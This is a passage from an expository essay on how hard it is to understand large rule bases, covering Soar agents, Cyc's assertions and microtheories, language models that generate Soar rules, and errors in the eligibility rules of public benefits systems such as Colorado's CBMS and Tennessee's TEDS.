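The researchers deleted 111 rules, added 59 and changed 65, so the net saving of 52 rules understates how much they revised. Of the deleted rules, 44 had existed only to keep different levels consistent, and such rules require a developer to think about the whole hierarchy. Another main cause of the wing's large fall in rule firings was that the agents now stored their steering commands at the top level, where every subtask could access them, so the wing stopped issuing the same command twice.

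A change meant to keep facts consistent also made missile launches about three and a half times slower. The researchers had split the launch into separate subtasks, and Soar often restarted one of them because the aircraft had moved, so the agent had to aim again. No enemy escaped because of the delay.

The conversion also showed how much the old rules had depended on the old architecture. One subtask pushed the fire button and then counted a few seconds while the missile cleared the aircraft. It could start only if no missile was in the air, so under the new method Soar deleted it as soon as the missile launched. The agent never finished waiting or went on to guide the missile by radar. Instead, it kept pushing the button until it had fired all its missiles, without success. The researchers had to make the waiting a separate subtask.

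A clean-up rule failed for a similar reason. It deleted an agent's working notes if a subtask was still selected but the conditions for starting it no longer held. The rule sounds sensible to a reader, but it could fire only while the agent's knowledge was inconsistent, and the new method never let an inconsistency last long enough for that to happen.

In a second test, with agents that stacked blocks, the new method revealed that the old rules covered only starting positions in which the gripper was empty. Soar could now interrupt a subtask while the gripper held a block, so the researchers had to write 16 rules to handle that case. The old agent would have failed on any problem that began with a block in the gripper.

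The method makes one kind of change easier for a maintainer to predict. Someone who edits the counting rules no longer has to search the levels above for everything that might make the count wrong. Wray and Laird also found that repeated restarts pointed them to badly divided subtasks, whereas inconsistencies had previously shown up only as strange behaviour. But they used the number of rules as a rough measure of development effort and didn't test whether other people understood the new agents better. They accept that developers need to understand the architecture more deeply to benefit.

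### A catalogue of developers' problems

Stale facts were one of many problems that developers of Soar and ACT-R models faced. *A High-Level Symbolic Representation for Intelligent Agents across Multiple Architectures* (Crossman, Wray and colleagues, 2004), a study for the US Air Force, catalogued these problems. Most of the team worked at Soar Technology, a company that builds such models, and each developer described at least two problems from experience. The two architectures shared most of the problems.

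In one example, an agent keeps a record of a tank, which should contain the tank's location, weapons and crew. Other work may interrupt the agent at any time, so it also has to note how far it has got. Developers usually put these notes, called process tags, in the tank's record. One process marks the tank as assessed, another as targeted and a third as fired on, and the record soon mixes facts about the tank with facts about the agent's progress. When developers remove a process, some of its tags stay behind, and it is often hard to know which tags the rules still use.

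Emergent control flow is harder to follow when rules depend on tags that other rules set. For example, such a tag may determine when the rule "if the tank has not been assessed, then assess it" fires. To learn when the rule will fire, a reader has to find every rule that sets or removes the tag.

The catalogue describes the same difficulty more generally. Developers often have to write one simple procedure as many small rules, whose dependencies are "implicit and hard to understand and track". For example, one printed rule tests whether an agent's partner knows the intentions of another aircraft, and whether the agent has a value for those intentions. Together, the two conditions mean that the agent learned the intentions from its partner, but readers can't see this from the rule alone because it depends on when other rules set the first condition.

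Neither Soar nor ACT-R gave developers a simple way to write a condition like "if all the units have acknowledged their orders". Some developers used complicated logic instead, and others had the agent keep a count of the replies, which added another stored fact that somebody had to keep correct.

This is testimony from practitioners. Crossman and colleagues did not measure comprehension, time developers or count their mistakes, and they compiled the catalogue to guide the design of a language they were proposing. Wray worked on both this study and the one on stale facts, so the two are not fully independent. Still, these were experienced developers describing faults in the kind of program they built for a living.

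Their proposed language, HLSR, would let a developer write a model once and compile it for either architecture. It keeps process tags in a separate object linked to the tank, and the compiler records which steps an agent has taken towards a goal. The team translated one example by hand and wrote a compiler for part of the language. Three members then scored HLSR against their own six requirements and judged that it fully met none of them, though they said the exercise was not scientific.

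Crossman and colleagues expected the compiled models to be perhaps five to ten times larger than usual. Developers could read the shorter original, but the architecture would run the longer version, so they would need a debugger that connected the two to follow a trace. The team had not yet built one, and noted that earlier languages of this kind had struggled to attract users because their debugging tools were poor.

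### Herbal

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University took a similar approach with Herbal, a language and graphical editor that eventually produced rules for Soar, ACT-R and a third system, Jess. A developer describes states, operators, conditions and actions, and can record the intention behind each one. These records let users get answers to common questions about the finished model from the model itself. MYCIN's rules lacked this kind of information, but someone using Herbal still has to write it down.

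The evaluations mainly measured how quickly people could build models. In *Real World Behavioral Modeling with the Herbal High-level Language*, Ritter and Haynes (2006) report that 60 people had used Herbal and that early data suggested they worked three to seven times faster than people writing Soar code. In *Building Large Learning Models with Herbal*, Paik, Kim and colleagues describe a model of a person doing 14 spreadsheet subtasks. Two programmers produced its 541 ACT-R rules in four hours, or about 0.9 minutes of work per rule. The team estimates that this was 20 times faster than writing Soar and five times faster than Yost's TAQL, but both estimates assume that one ACT-R rule is equivalent to about two Soar rules.

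This may have been the largest ACT-R model up to then by number of rules, but it was simpler than its size suggests. The task was a long sequence of steps, many of which the model used only once. In the version for a novice user, Paik and colleagues stored the steps as 542 facts and needed only nine rules to work through them. Rules in a model like this have few chances to interfere with each other, so it can't show whether Herbal helps developers foresee something like the stale count.

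There is less evidence about comprehension. *Increasing efficiency of the development of user models* (2005) concludes that languages like Herbal can make models easier to modify and understand, especially when a model reuses many of its own structures. It supports this with lessons from earlier languages and an example model. *Evaluating design* (2009) reports a study of Herbal as a tool for teaching rule-based programming, which led to suggestions for improving Herbal. Such a study can reveal what confuses students, but it provides little evidence about maintaining a large model for years.

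### Rules that the architecture learns

Soar and ACT-R can also create rules. After a Soar agent solves a problem in a subtask, the architecture can store a new rule that leads directly from the original conditions to the result. ACT-R can combine two or more rules into one. A person can read these learned rules because they have the usual if-then form, but can't ask an author to explain them, as Clancey could when MYCIN's rules puzzled him.

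A learned rule can also be useless in a way that isn't obvious. Suppose an agent stores a fact while a traffic light is red and uses it after the light has turned green. Soar may then learn a rule that can never fire because it requires the light to be red and green at once. Dynamic Hierarchical Justification prevents this by deleting facts that depended on the red light as soon as the light changes.

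Crossman and colleagues also found that the architectures learn in small pieces, and that larger units of behaviour are almost impossible to identify among them unless the developer manages the learning very carefully. The team had no way to translate learned rules back into HLSR, so a developer who read only the HLSR version would miss any rules the model had learned.

### Rules that language models write

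Language models can now write Soar rules from a description in ordinary English. In *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one model writes the rules and Soar runs them. A second model then reads the trace and the number of decision cycles, and suggests improvements for the next attempt. Both models can consult a collection of Soar documentation and example rules. XCON's developers had worked in much the same way, by running the program and correcting what went wrong.

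The researchers tested the system on 100 puzzles about measuring an amount of water with two or three unmarked jugs. They compared it with a basic set of hand-written rules and with language models that received those rules as a single example. A run failed if it took more than 500,000 cycles.

| Source of the rules | All puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Average cycles, as a multiple of the minimum |
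|---|---|---|---|
| Person, basic rules | 84% | 47% | 3,390 |
| Larger Gemini model, one example | 55% | 20% | 2,553 |
| Smaller Gemini model with NL2GenSym | 86% | 77% | 1.76 |
| Qwen model, one example | 66% | 47% | 2,593 |
| Same Qwen model with NL2GenSym | 91% | 87% | 1.98 |

Removing the second model from NL2GenSym cut the success rate by 23 percentage points. Without an example or the rest of the system, the language models solved none of the puzzles. That last result is probably out of date, because these were 2025 models and current ones are much more capable.

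The gain in efficiency is large, but nobody had optimised the hand-written rules, and a skilled Soar developer would have done much better than the result in the first row. The hand-written rules also solved every easy and medium puzzle, while the two NL2GenSym versions failed on a few. The example collection included fragments of existing Soar strategies for the same type of puzzle, which makes it harder to judge how original the generated strategies were.

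Some of those strategies are easy to understand. For measuring one litre with jugs of seven and nine litres, the system produced rules that prevented it from returning to an earlier state and favoured any move that would reach the goal immediately. With these rules, the system took 17.5 cycles on average, against a minimum of 13. But Yuan and colleagues measured only success and speed, and did not test whether people could predict what the rules would do. They accept that showing that the rules are interpretable would take a fuller analysis, on more kinds of problem.

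Easier rule writing removes much of the tedious work in Crossman's catalogue, but it also lets a rule base grow faster than people can learn it. A maintainer can ask a language model why a rule has a certain condition, but has to check that the answer matches what the rule does. *NL2CA* (2025) uses language models to derive production rules from people's written accounts of their own experience. If the developers keep those accounts, a maintainer can compare each rule with a human explanation, which is a partial safeguard.

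## Cyc and its millions of assertions (1984 to now)

Cyc is probably the largest rule base that people have written mainly by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give programs the everyday knowledge that systems like MYCIN and XCON lacked, such as that most people sleep at night and don't like being woken by loud noises. Cyc consists of logical assertions, not production rules. An assertion describes the world and doesn't delete facts when a program uses it, so it can't use up a slot that another assertion needs, the way Vent-slot did. In this respect, Cyc should be easier to understand than a production system of the same size.

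### From 400 encyclopedia articles to 25 million assertions

Lenat planned to spend ten years encoding 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. *Evaluating CYC* (2016), a set of notes on how outsiders might assess the project, describes this plan. Its author, Ernest Davis, is a computer scientist at New York University, not the Davis who worked on MYCIN. The project is still running, and Lenat's company, Cycorp, has owned it since the mid-1990s.

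Cyc's language, CycL, extends standard predicate logic. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues at Cycorp describe it in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (2006). In CycL, `(genls HelicopterLanding Event)` means that every helicopter landing is an event. Longer assertions use variables and "implies" to express if-then statements. Nearly all assertions are defaults, which hold unless there is an exception.

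The language also catches some nonsense by restricting what each relation can connect. The relation for biological mothers requires the child to be an animal and the mother to be a female animal, so Cyc would reject a statement that someone is the biological mother of a prime number.

The sizes below come from Davis, from Matuszek and colleagues, from Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (an undated brochure from about 2020) and from Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 history of the project.

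| Date | Version | Concepts | Facts alone | Facts and rules together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Full Cyc | Over 250,000 | – | Over 2.2 million | Matuszek and colleagues |
| 2006 | OpenCyc, a free subset | 47,000 | – | 306,000 | Matuszek and colleagues |
| 2012 | OpenCyc 4.0 | 239,000 | 2,039,000 | – | Davis |
| 2016 | ResearchCyc, licensed to researchers | 500,000 | 5,000,000 | – | Davis |
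| About 2020 | Full Cyc | About 1.5 million | – | Over 25 million | Cycorp |
| 2025 | Full Cyc | – | – | About 30 million | Liu |

None of these sources gives a separate count of rules. Cycorp's brochure lists "tens of millions of rules" in one place and 25 million "rules and assertions" in another, and one summary describes Liu's total as rules while another describes it as assertions. The difference matters because a single rule with variables can affect conclusions about thousands of concepts, while a fact such as "dogs are mammals" has more predictable effects. Most of the facts in OpenCyc 4.0 were simple classifications like this.

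Each assertion may be readable, but a person who read one every ten seconds would need about 35 years of full-time work to get through all 25 million.

### One assertion in English

Matuszek and colleagues print this assertion from Cyc:

`(relationExistsAll victim Event Victim-UnfortunatePerson)`

It means that for every unfortunate victim, there is an event in which that person was the victim. This is obvious in English, but reading it from the symbols takes some knowledge. `relationExistsAll` is an abbreviation for a whole rule, and the order of the words inside it matters. CycL has a related form in which "All" comes before "Exists", which Cycorp uses to express that all dogs have four legs. With that form, the assertion would mean that every event has an unfortunate victim, which is false. The reader must also know that `Event` is a very broad class that includes helicopter landings,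 and that `victim` connects an event to a person, in that order.

Even Cycorp's own staff made mistakes when they explained this assertion. Matuszek and colleagues expand it into three simpler statements, and the third, `(isa ?SOMEVICTIM Event)`, makes the victim an event. The first also seems to put the person and the event in the wrong order, judging by how the paper explains a similar relation. These mistakes are in the paper, not in Cyc, whose constraints might well have caught the third statement. But they show how easily a fluent reader can miss a wrong symbol when the English beside it is right.

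Some assertions look odd because they block a conclusion that no human reader would draw. When the Cycorp team recorded that Martin Luther burned a papal document in 1520, they had to specify that the fire destroyed a copy. Otherwise Cyc could have inferred that the text itself no longer existed.

### Where an assertion holds

Few statements are true everywhere, so Cyc puts each assertion in a microtheory, a group of assertions that share assumptions and are true together in one context. One of Cycorp's examples is a microtheory for normal physical conditions, which contains "Fluorine is a gas". The developers state once, for the whole microtheory, that temperature and pressure are in the normal range. This makes explicit the kind of assumption that MYCIN's developers often hid in a rule's conditions or left out.

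Microtheories form a hierarchy, and each one inherits the assertions of the more general ones. Assertions within a microtheory must be consistent, but separate microtheories can contradict each other, for example when they describe different periods or the opinions of two experts. Cyc can then report what each expert would advise and why.

An invented case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose someone creates a microtheory for a laboratory that works at −196 °C, where fluorine is a liquid. This causes no trouble as long as the microtheory doesn't inherit from the one for normal conditions, where fluorine is a gas. Later, a colleague adds that inheritance link to reuse some ordinary facts about glass. Cyc now has arguments that fluorine in the laboratory is a gas and that it is a liquid. If neither argument is clearly stronger, Cyc accepts neither conclusion and can no longer answer whether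 the fluorine is liquid, even though nobody edited either statement and both are correct in their own contexts.

To tell where "Fluorine is a gas" holds, a reader therefore needs information that isn't in the assertion's text: which microtheory contains it, what that microtheory assumes, which others inherit from it, and whether any of those contain exceptions.

Davis cites a finding by Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran (2010), in *Usability of upper level ontologies*, that microtheories in the licensed version of Cyc were 50 levels deep in places. A microtheory at the bottom of such a chain inherits from at least 49 others. Davis asks whether this depth is useful, an unavoidable result of Cyc's design, or carelessness that somebody should clean up. A long chain can be easy to follow if each level has a clear purpose, but anyone who adds an assertion near the top has to consider everything below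 it.

The consistency requirement is also loose in practice. Cycorp compares Cyc's contexts to the surface of the earth, which is round but looks flat from any one place. Nearby contexts are "mostly consistent", and when a search reaches distant ones and meets a contradiction, Cyc treats the contradiction as a signal to stop searching in that direction. Whether Cyc finds an answer may therefore depend on where the search stopped, which isn't written in any assertion.

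### How Cyc finds an answer

A general theorem prover, which searches for proofs with a few standard logical steps, was far too slow at finding what followed from Cyc's assertions. By 1990, when Guha and Lenat published *Cyc: A Midterm Report*, the developers had divided the system into two levels. People write assertions at the epistemological level, in a form close to ordinary logic. The heuristic level holds the same content in forms that a computer can search faster.

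By Cycorp's count, the second level has grown to over 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, many with their own data structures and algorithms. Their tasks range from general ones, such as following chains of classes, to ones as narrow as balancing chemical equations.

In a simple case, a reader can ignore the modules. People write one assertion that dogs are at least partly tangible. At the heuristic level, about a dozen links run from dogs through canines, mammals and animals to partly tangible things. Cyc can store the end points of such chains in advance and then answer in one step. A patient reader would reach the same answer from the assertions.

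Several modules may be able to help with a harder question. Cyc picks one or two to work for a while, and they can pass parts of the problem to others. Cyc uses further rules to decide when to change tactics, for instance by trying to disprove a statement instead of proving it. Cycorp estimates that Cyc spends about 9% of its time on these decisions and another 1% on whether to adopt a different strategy altogether.

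A person who knew every relevant assertion would know what Cyc could conclude, but to predict what it will conclude in the time available, they would also need to know how its modules work and how it chooses among them. Davis lists three ways Cyc could have the necessary knowledge and still fail: its methods may be too weak, the search may take too long, or it may rank a wrong answer above the right one.

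Cycorp can fairly reply that the modules don't change what the assertions mean. If a module reaches a correct conclusion, a reader can check the argument in CycL without knowing how the module found it. But this doesn't help a maintainer who wants to know why an expected answer never appeared.

### What outsiders could and couldn't inspect

Davis thinks that almost all of Cyc's assertions are probably true, because people wrote them by hand. An evaluator can test a program that collects facts automatically from the web by sampling a few hundred facts and counting the false ones. The same test would reveal little about Cyc, where the harder questions are what is missing and whether Cyc can use the assertions it has.

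The one exception he suspects is that different authors may have used the same symbol in slightly different senses, so that one assertion is true in one sense and a second is true in another. Each assertion would look correct on its own, and only a very careful analysis would find the problem. Clancey had resolved similar shifts in meaning in MYCIN with the rule authors' help. That would be much harder with Cyc, whose authors have put more than 2,000 person-years into it since 1984.

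Davis also writes that "by all reports" newcomers find Cyc hard to use, and its internals even harder to inspect. From talking to people, he had the impression that Cycorp had put comparatively little effort into making it user-friendly. The last extensive description of Cyc was a 1990 book, which he found hard to read and which focused on architecture instead of content. Very few worked examples had appeared since, and most only combined class membership with constraints on what a relation can connect.

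This is weak evidence about how hard Cyc is to understand. Davis was passing on other people's experience, and he called his notes preliminary. The figure of 50 levels describes the structure of one licensed version and doesn't measure how well anyone coped with it. Davis proposed a better test: have recent computer science graduates learn to use Cyc and try to make acceptable changes to it. He recognised that nobody could run a thorough evaluation without Cycorp's help.

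Outsiders have had more success with OpenCyc, the public part of Cyc. Forbus (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, calls it "a very useful formalization" of basic concepts, and his group at Northwestern University built it into their own knowledge base. Experienced researchers can evidently learn OpenCyc well enough to reuse it. But it is mostly definitions and classes, so it leaves out many of the rules that would make the full system's behaviour hard to predict.

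### Step-by-step justifications and paying users

Cycorp bases its case mainly on traces, claiming that Cyc can always explain a conclusion step by step. Every assertion has at least one justification, which leads back to who stated it, when, and in what context. Cyc also keeps the arguments for and against each possible answer. The full chain may have a thousand steps, so Cyc translates a few important ones into English and lets the user expand any of them. Users who disagree can enter their own knowledge, which overrides Cyc's in that context.

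A project at the Cleveland Clinic shows how such an explanation can help. Researchers typed questions in English to find patients for studies. One search was for patients who had their appendix removed in 2016 "and" 2017. Cyc had an assertion that a part removed from an object generally can't be removed again, so it could infer that "and" had to mean "or". A doctor who saw that step would understand it immediately and could judge whether it was right.

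MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) also reported on the project, and described the chain of reasoning as something Cyc should provide along with the list of patients. This is good evidence that people wanted traces, but it doesn't show how often the doctors read them or whether the few steps Cyc selected were the ones most likely to be wrong.

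For maintenance, the company offers web forms and menus designed for each client, and tools for editing the rule base and rerunning old tests. Its specialists sometimes interview a client's experts for only four or five hours before starting to enter knowledge. They can work this quickly because they reuse most of what Cyc already contains. For one network security application, they had to expand the rule base by only one part in 10,000, which would be about 2,500 assertions in a base of 25 million.

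Reuse makes Cyc easier to extend but harder to change safely. According to Cycorp, over 95% of the knowledge that an application uses to produce an answer is years old, and about ten years old on average. A client who fully understands the 2,500 new assertions therefore still depends on many older ones written by strangers. Cyc has used one assertion about blockages, that pressure rises upstream and falls downstream, for oil pipelines, blood vessels, traffic and drinking straws. Anyone who corrected it for traffic would have to check how the change affected the other three.

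Cyc's developers avoided repetition and accepted that a change might affect distant parts of the system, whereas Compton's group had put up with repetition to keep corrections local. Microtheories limit how far a change reaches, since a developer can put the correction in a microtheory that covers only traffic. The developer still has to find the right place for it in the hierarchy.

Cycorp also points to its customers, who by its account include more than half of the world's 15 largest companies. Davis accepts that these customers must be reasonably satisfied, because they had paid the bills for 30 years, but says their satisfaction is hard to interpret without knowing how they use Cyc. Digital was also satisfied with XCON's output while XCON's maintainers struggled to change the rules. Customers can judge whether an answer is useful and its explanation convincing, but they usually don't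 see how much work it takes Cycorp's staff to keep the whole system consistent.

### Liu's history and the proposal for a shared resource

After extensive archival research, Yuxi Liu concluded that Cyc had failed. That verdict concerns Lenat's larger ambition for artificial intelligence, not whether people can understand the rule base. Liu's findings on secrecy are more relevant to that question. Academics found the system difficult to use, the published papers were mostly about putting knowledge into Cyc, and around 2015 somebody deliberately removed most of the public information about it.

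Liu and Cycorp could both be right, because a hospital may get a clear explanation of each answer while no outsider can examine the rule base that produced it. Secrecy also makes it hard to say why outsiders struggled. A newcomer who has poor documentation and sees only a small part of the content might fail even if the full system were well organised. Cyc's symbolic form meant people could inspect it in principle, but few had permission, which would have been a problem even with a much smaller system.

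Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, propose a more open alternative. Their paper came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers and isn't hostile to Cyc. Its co-authors include Forbus and Michael Witbrock, who also helped write the 2006 introduction to CycL at Cycorp. Like Lenat, they want a large body of knowledge that people can "examine and verify", but they would have many groups publish it in separate modules, which an engineer could install as easily as a software library. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the context in which it applies.

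Openness would let outsiders run the tests that Davis asked for. Modules would reduce how much one person has to read, provided they stay independent. But Chaudhri and colleagues want links across subjects, such as those between environmental and health knowledge, and each link gives a maintainer another module to consider. They also want the combination of modules to vary with the problem, so a user would still have to know which contexts apply.

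They acknowledge that large knowledge resources become hard for casual users to understand, and suggest using language models as intermediaries. Lenat had also proposed joining Cyc with language models, in a paper with Gary Marcus. A newcomer could use a model to avoid learning CycL, and to find out what `relationExistsAll` means. But the newcomer would be reading a paraphrase, and the mistaken expansion of the victim assertion shows that a correct English sentence can accompany incorrect symbols.

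### Cyc in 2026

Lenat died in 2023, but Cycorp was still selling products based on Cyc in mid-2026, mainly to hospitals. Cycorp says on its home page, *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI*, that more than 200 hospitals trust its software. The products help staff assign billing codes, challenge refused insurance claims and decide what level of care a patient needs. Cycorp still advertises explanations that auditors can check against a patient's record. The home page gives no evidence of how well the people who maintain Cyc can predict the effects of their changes.

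## Eligibility rules in public benefit systems (2004 to now)

Courts and government auditors have examined some of the rule bases used to decide who receives public benefits, and much more closely than outsiders have examined Cyc. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and much of it concerns Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Each state runs Medicaid under federal law with its own eligibility system.

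### From statute to decision table

An eligibility rule is usually rewritten several times before software can apply it. A legislature passes a statute, and an agency writes regulations to fill in the details and a policy manual for its staff. Analysts then turn the manual into software requirements, and programmers turn those into rules. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes the final form, in which the policy is stored in decision tables and a separate rules engine applies them to the facts of each case.

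The meaning can change at every step. Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, argues that programmers often lack knowledge of benefits policy and prefer yes-or-no questions, which are easy to code. One of her examples is the federal limit on food stamps, which gives unemployed adults without children only three months of help. The limit has six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer might be tempted to write only this:

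- If an adult is unemployed, has no children and has received food stamps for three months, then stop the payments.

Anyone can read this rule and say what it does. To notice what is missing, the reader has to know the regulation as well.

Officials may also cause errors, by misreading the law before anyone writes code or by choosing a policy because it is easy to automate. A legal services worker cited by Citron said that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of policies that would have been difficult and expensive to program. A correct rule can also become wrong when the law changes. Colorado's programmers, for example, were late in entering new cost-of-living adjustments, and the old rules gave wrong amounts until they did.

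### Colorado's 900 incorrect rules

Colorado launched its Benefits Management System, CBMS, in September 2004, after a pilot of only 20 days in a few counties. It handled Medicaid, food stamps and welfare payments. State employees wrote the decision tables, and the contractor EDS built the rules engine. By April 2007, according to Citron, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. Her evidence is mainly the state's own release notes, which list corrections to the tables. They include these:

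| What CBMS did | What the law required | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women who were not in an "approved facility" | No such condition | February 2005 |
| Ignored phone bills when working out food stamps | Phone bills count as an expense | April 2005 |
| Gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours | Students generally had to work 20 hours a week | July 2005 |
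| Refused Medicaid to a child's relatives because the child had it | No such condition | December 2006 |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | A drug conviction matters only if a court also found misuse of food stamps | February 2007 |
| Refused Medicaid to some patients with breast or cervical cancer because of their income or assets | No such limits | March 2007 |

Someone could have found any of these mistakes by comparing the decision table with the regulation. A newspaper described the rule for cancer patients in May 2005, but Colorado took almost two more years to correct it.

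CBMS made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. The official error rate for food stamps, which is clearly a narrower measure, rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Some of these errors may have come from wrong data rather than wrong rules.

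Caseworkers reviewed the system's decisions before they became final, but this didn't prevent the errors. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. When workers knew a rule was wrong, they entered fictitious facts to get the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Once somebody corrected a rule, the false data that had compensated for it could cause new errors.

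The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed CBMS in 2005 and counted 175 defects in the Medicaid rules alone. It blamed them partly on programmers who had misinterpreted policy. EDS had not tested the coded policy for mistakes before the launch, and Deloitte urged it to test the existing rules and every change to them. CBMS also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so nobody could trace its reasoning as MYCIN's users could in 1975. People who lost benefits couldn't readily tell whether a rule was wrong or the system had the wrong facts about them.

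The failure came to light because it was so large, and a class-action lawsuit added to the pressure to fix it. Citron suspects, plausibly, that a system with fewer or less dramatic errors could keep its illegal rules for much longer. Citron doesn't give the total number of rules in CBMS, so the figure of 900 can't be converted into an error rate. It also counts a rule that affected a handful of people the same as one that affected thousands.

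### Arkansas's formula for home care

Arkansas pays for attendants who help people with severe physical disabilities at home. The state used to rely on nurses' assessments to set each person's hours of help, then switched to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. The formula uses a person's assessment to assign them to a group, which determines their hours.

The people who sued the state alleged that the change had cut their hours of care by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would leave someone who had 56 hours a week with about 32. A court temporarily barred the state from reducing the plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that temporary order in November 2017. The justices agreed that the cuts threatened irreparable harm and that the plaintiffs were likely to win.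 They also held that people didn't have to go through the agency's own appeals before suing.

People whose attendants stopped coming in the afternoon noticed the change immediately, but its cause was much harder to find. A nurse who cuts someone's hours can give a reason, while a formula produces only a group and a number. It took lawsuits to bring out details of the method and its software. Brant Fries, who had led the method's development, testified about it in a separate federal case in October 2016. Press reports on the litigation later described mistakes in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy.

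*The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a law article that cites Fries's testimony, places the case in a longer history. It concludes that programmers put wrong rules into benefit systems "more often by mistake or inattention", and that the systems then cut or ended people's benefits without explanation.

### Renewals that tested the whole household

States normally check once a year whether each person on Medicaid still qualifies. They must first try to renew coverage automatically, using information they already have, such as wage records. If that isn't enough, the state sends a form, and people who don't return it can lose their coverage. States suspended most disenrollments during the COVID-19 pandemic and could resume them from April 2023.

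Federal rules require a separate automatic check for each person. In many states, the software treated the household as a unit instead. Put as production rules, the difference is small:

- *Required*: for each member of the household, if that member qualifies, then renew that member.
- *Programmed*: if every member of the household qualifies, then renew the household.

Suppose a mother and daughter have an income of 150% of the federal poverty level, in a state that covers adults up to 138% and children up to 200%. Under the required rule, the daughter keeps her insurance automatically. Under the programmed rule, the mother's income blocks automatic renewal for both, and the state sends a form. If the mother ignores it because she knows she earns too much, her daughter loses coverage she is entitled to. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States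 to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) explains that every state has higher income limits for children than for parents, so the error mainly harmed children.

The two rules give the same result for anyone who lives alone and for households where everybody qualifies or nobody does. A team could run many test cases of these kinds without noticing a problem.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, found the fault during an investigation and wrote to all states on August 30, 2023. Three weeks later, CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that 30 states had reported the problem and that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. In a later audit, *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported 29 states and about 420,000 people,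 all of whom had their coverage back by January 2024. One of these states corrected its system before anyone lost coverage.

Nobody has published when each state's fault began. GAO reports that the requirement was long-standing and that CMS had not previously detected the violations. For about three years, the pandemic rules would have hidden most of the harm, because a failed renewal didn't end anyone's coverage.

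Illinois told GAO that it had programmed its system to check households because it had not interpreted federal guidance to require a check for each individual. The code apparently did what officials intended, so comparing every line with the state's own instructions would not have revealed the mistake, which was in the state's reading of federal law.

### Tennessee's TEDS

Tennessee's Medicaid agency, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In spring 2019 it began using TEDS, an eligibility system that Deloitte designed and built. TEDS applies "business rules" to test each person against dozens of eligibility categories in a set order. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found, after a five-day trial, that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

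Many of the faults involved people who had once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for poor people who are elderly or disabled. Several Medicaid categories protect people who lose SSI because another benefit starts or rises. The "Disabled Adult Child" category ignores a person's Social Security income. The "Pickle" category ignores only the cost-of-living increases since the person lost SSI.

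Michael Hill belonged in the Disabled Adult Child category, but when TennCare moved his records into TEDS in January 2019, the system put him in the Pickle category. To use invented figures, if the limit was $800 a month and he received $1,000 from Social Security, including $150 in later increases, he would have had no countable income as a Disabled Adult Child but $850 under the Pickle rules, which was over the limit. TEDS calculated that his income was too high and moved to end his coverage, without detecting that he still qualified as a Disabled Adult Child. His sister appealed in May 2019, and TennCare restored him to the right category in April 2020.

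The court found that TennCare did not properly load the data that marked people as Disabled Adult Children, or as eligible widows and widowers, until April 2023, about four years after the launch. The rules for these two categories may have been correct, but in rule-based terms, the facts that should have triggered them did not reach working memory. A program that checked the rules for contradictions or gaps would have missed the loading problem.

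TEDS merged DiJuana Davis's family with another because both had the same case number in an older system. TennCare then sent her letters to the wrong address and ended coverage for her and her five children when she didn't reply. She then couldn't have an operation that TennCare had already approved. Skai Anders, a child with spina bifida, lost coverage in 2019 when TEDS should have moved her to a transitional form of Medicaid. The parties agreed that a computer error was to blame but didn't identify the rule.

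In at least one case, two categories also interacted. Jeanne Gavigan, who has Down syndrome, qualified both as a Disabled Adult Child and in a category linked to a support program for people with developmental disabilities. A person can hold only one Medicaid category at a time, so if TennCare had changed hers to Disabled Adult Child, which she was legally entitled to, she would have lost the support program. A caseworker who knew the rules for only one category couldn't have foreseen this.

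TEDS also used if-then rules to write its letters. When it denied someone coverage, a rule inserted the statement "We looked at the facts we have for you." The rule checked whether TEDS had denied coverage, but not whether it had loaded the facts. Hill therefore received a false assurance, and the court found such letters misleading. Until December 2022, the letters also cited a 95-page set of regulations instead of the specific rule behind a decision. More than 179,000 people received letters with this citation. Kimberly Hagan, the official with the final say on the system's design, testified that TennCare had considered other changes more urgent.

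The state argued that TEDS was programmed to test people for every category before ending their coverage. It blamed wrong results on inaccurate data, workers' mistakes or some other defect, and pointed to its quality checks. The court didn't accept this as an excuse, since TennCare was responsible for its data and its workers too. But the state was partly right about the software, which matters when judging whether people could understand the rules. Much of the harm the court describes came from records that TennCare had converted badly or never loaded.

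In *Case Explainer*, Grusin and Edwards (2024) call the flaws pervasive, but their account was published by one of the organisations that brought the case. The ruling gives no estimate of how many people wrongly lost coverage, and the plaintiffs failed to prove some of their claims. Deloitte, the contractor, was not a defendant, so the ruling covers only the state's defence.

### Robodebt, a simple rule

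Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, did enormous harm with a simple rule. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the average with the fortnightly income the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the average was higher and the person couldn't show that their reports were correct, the government demanded money back.

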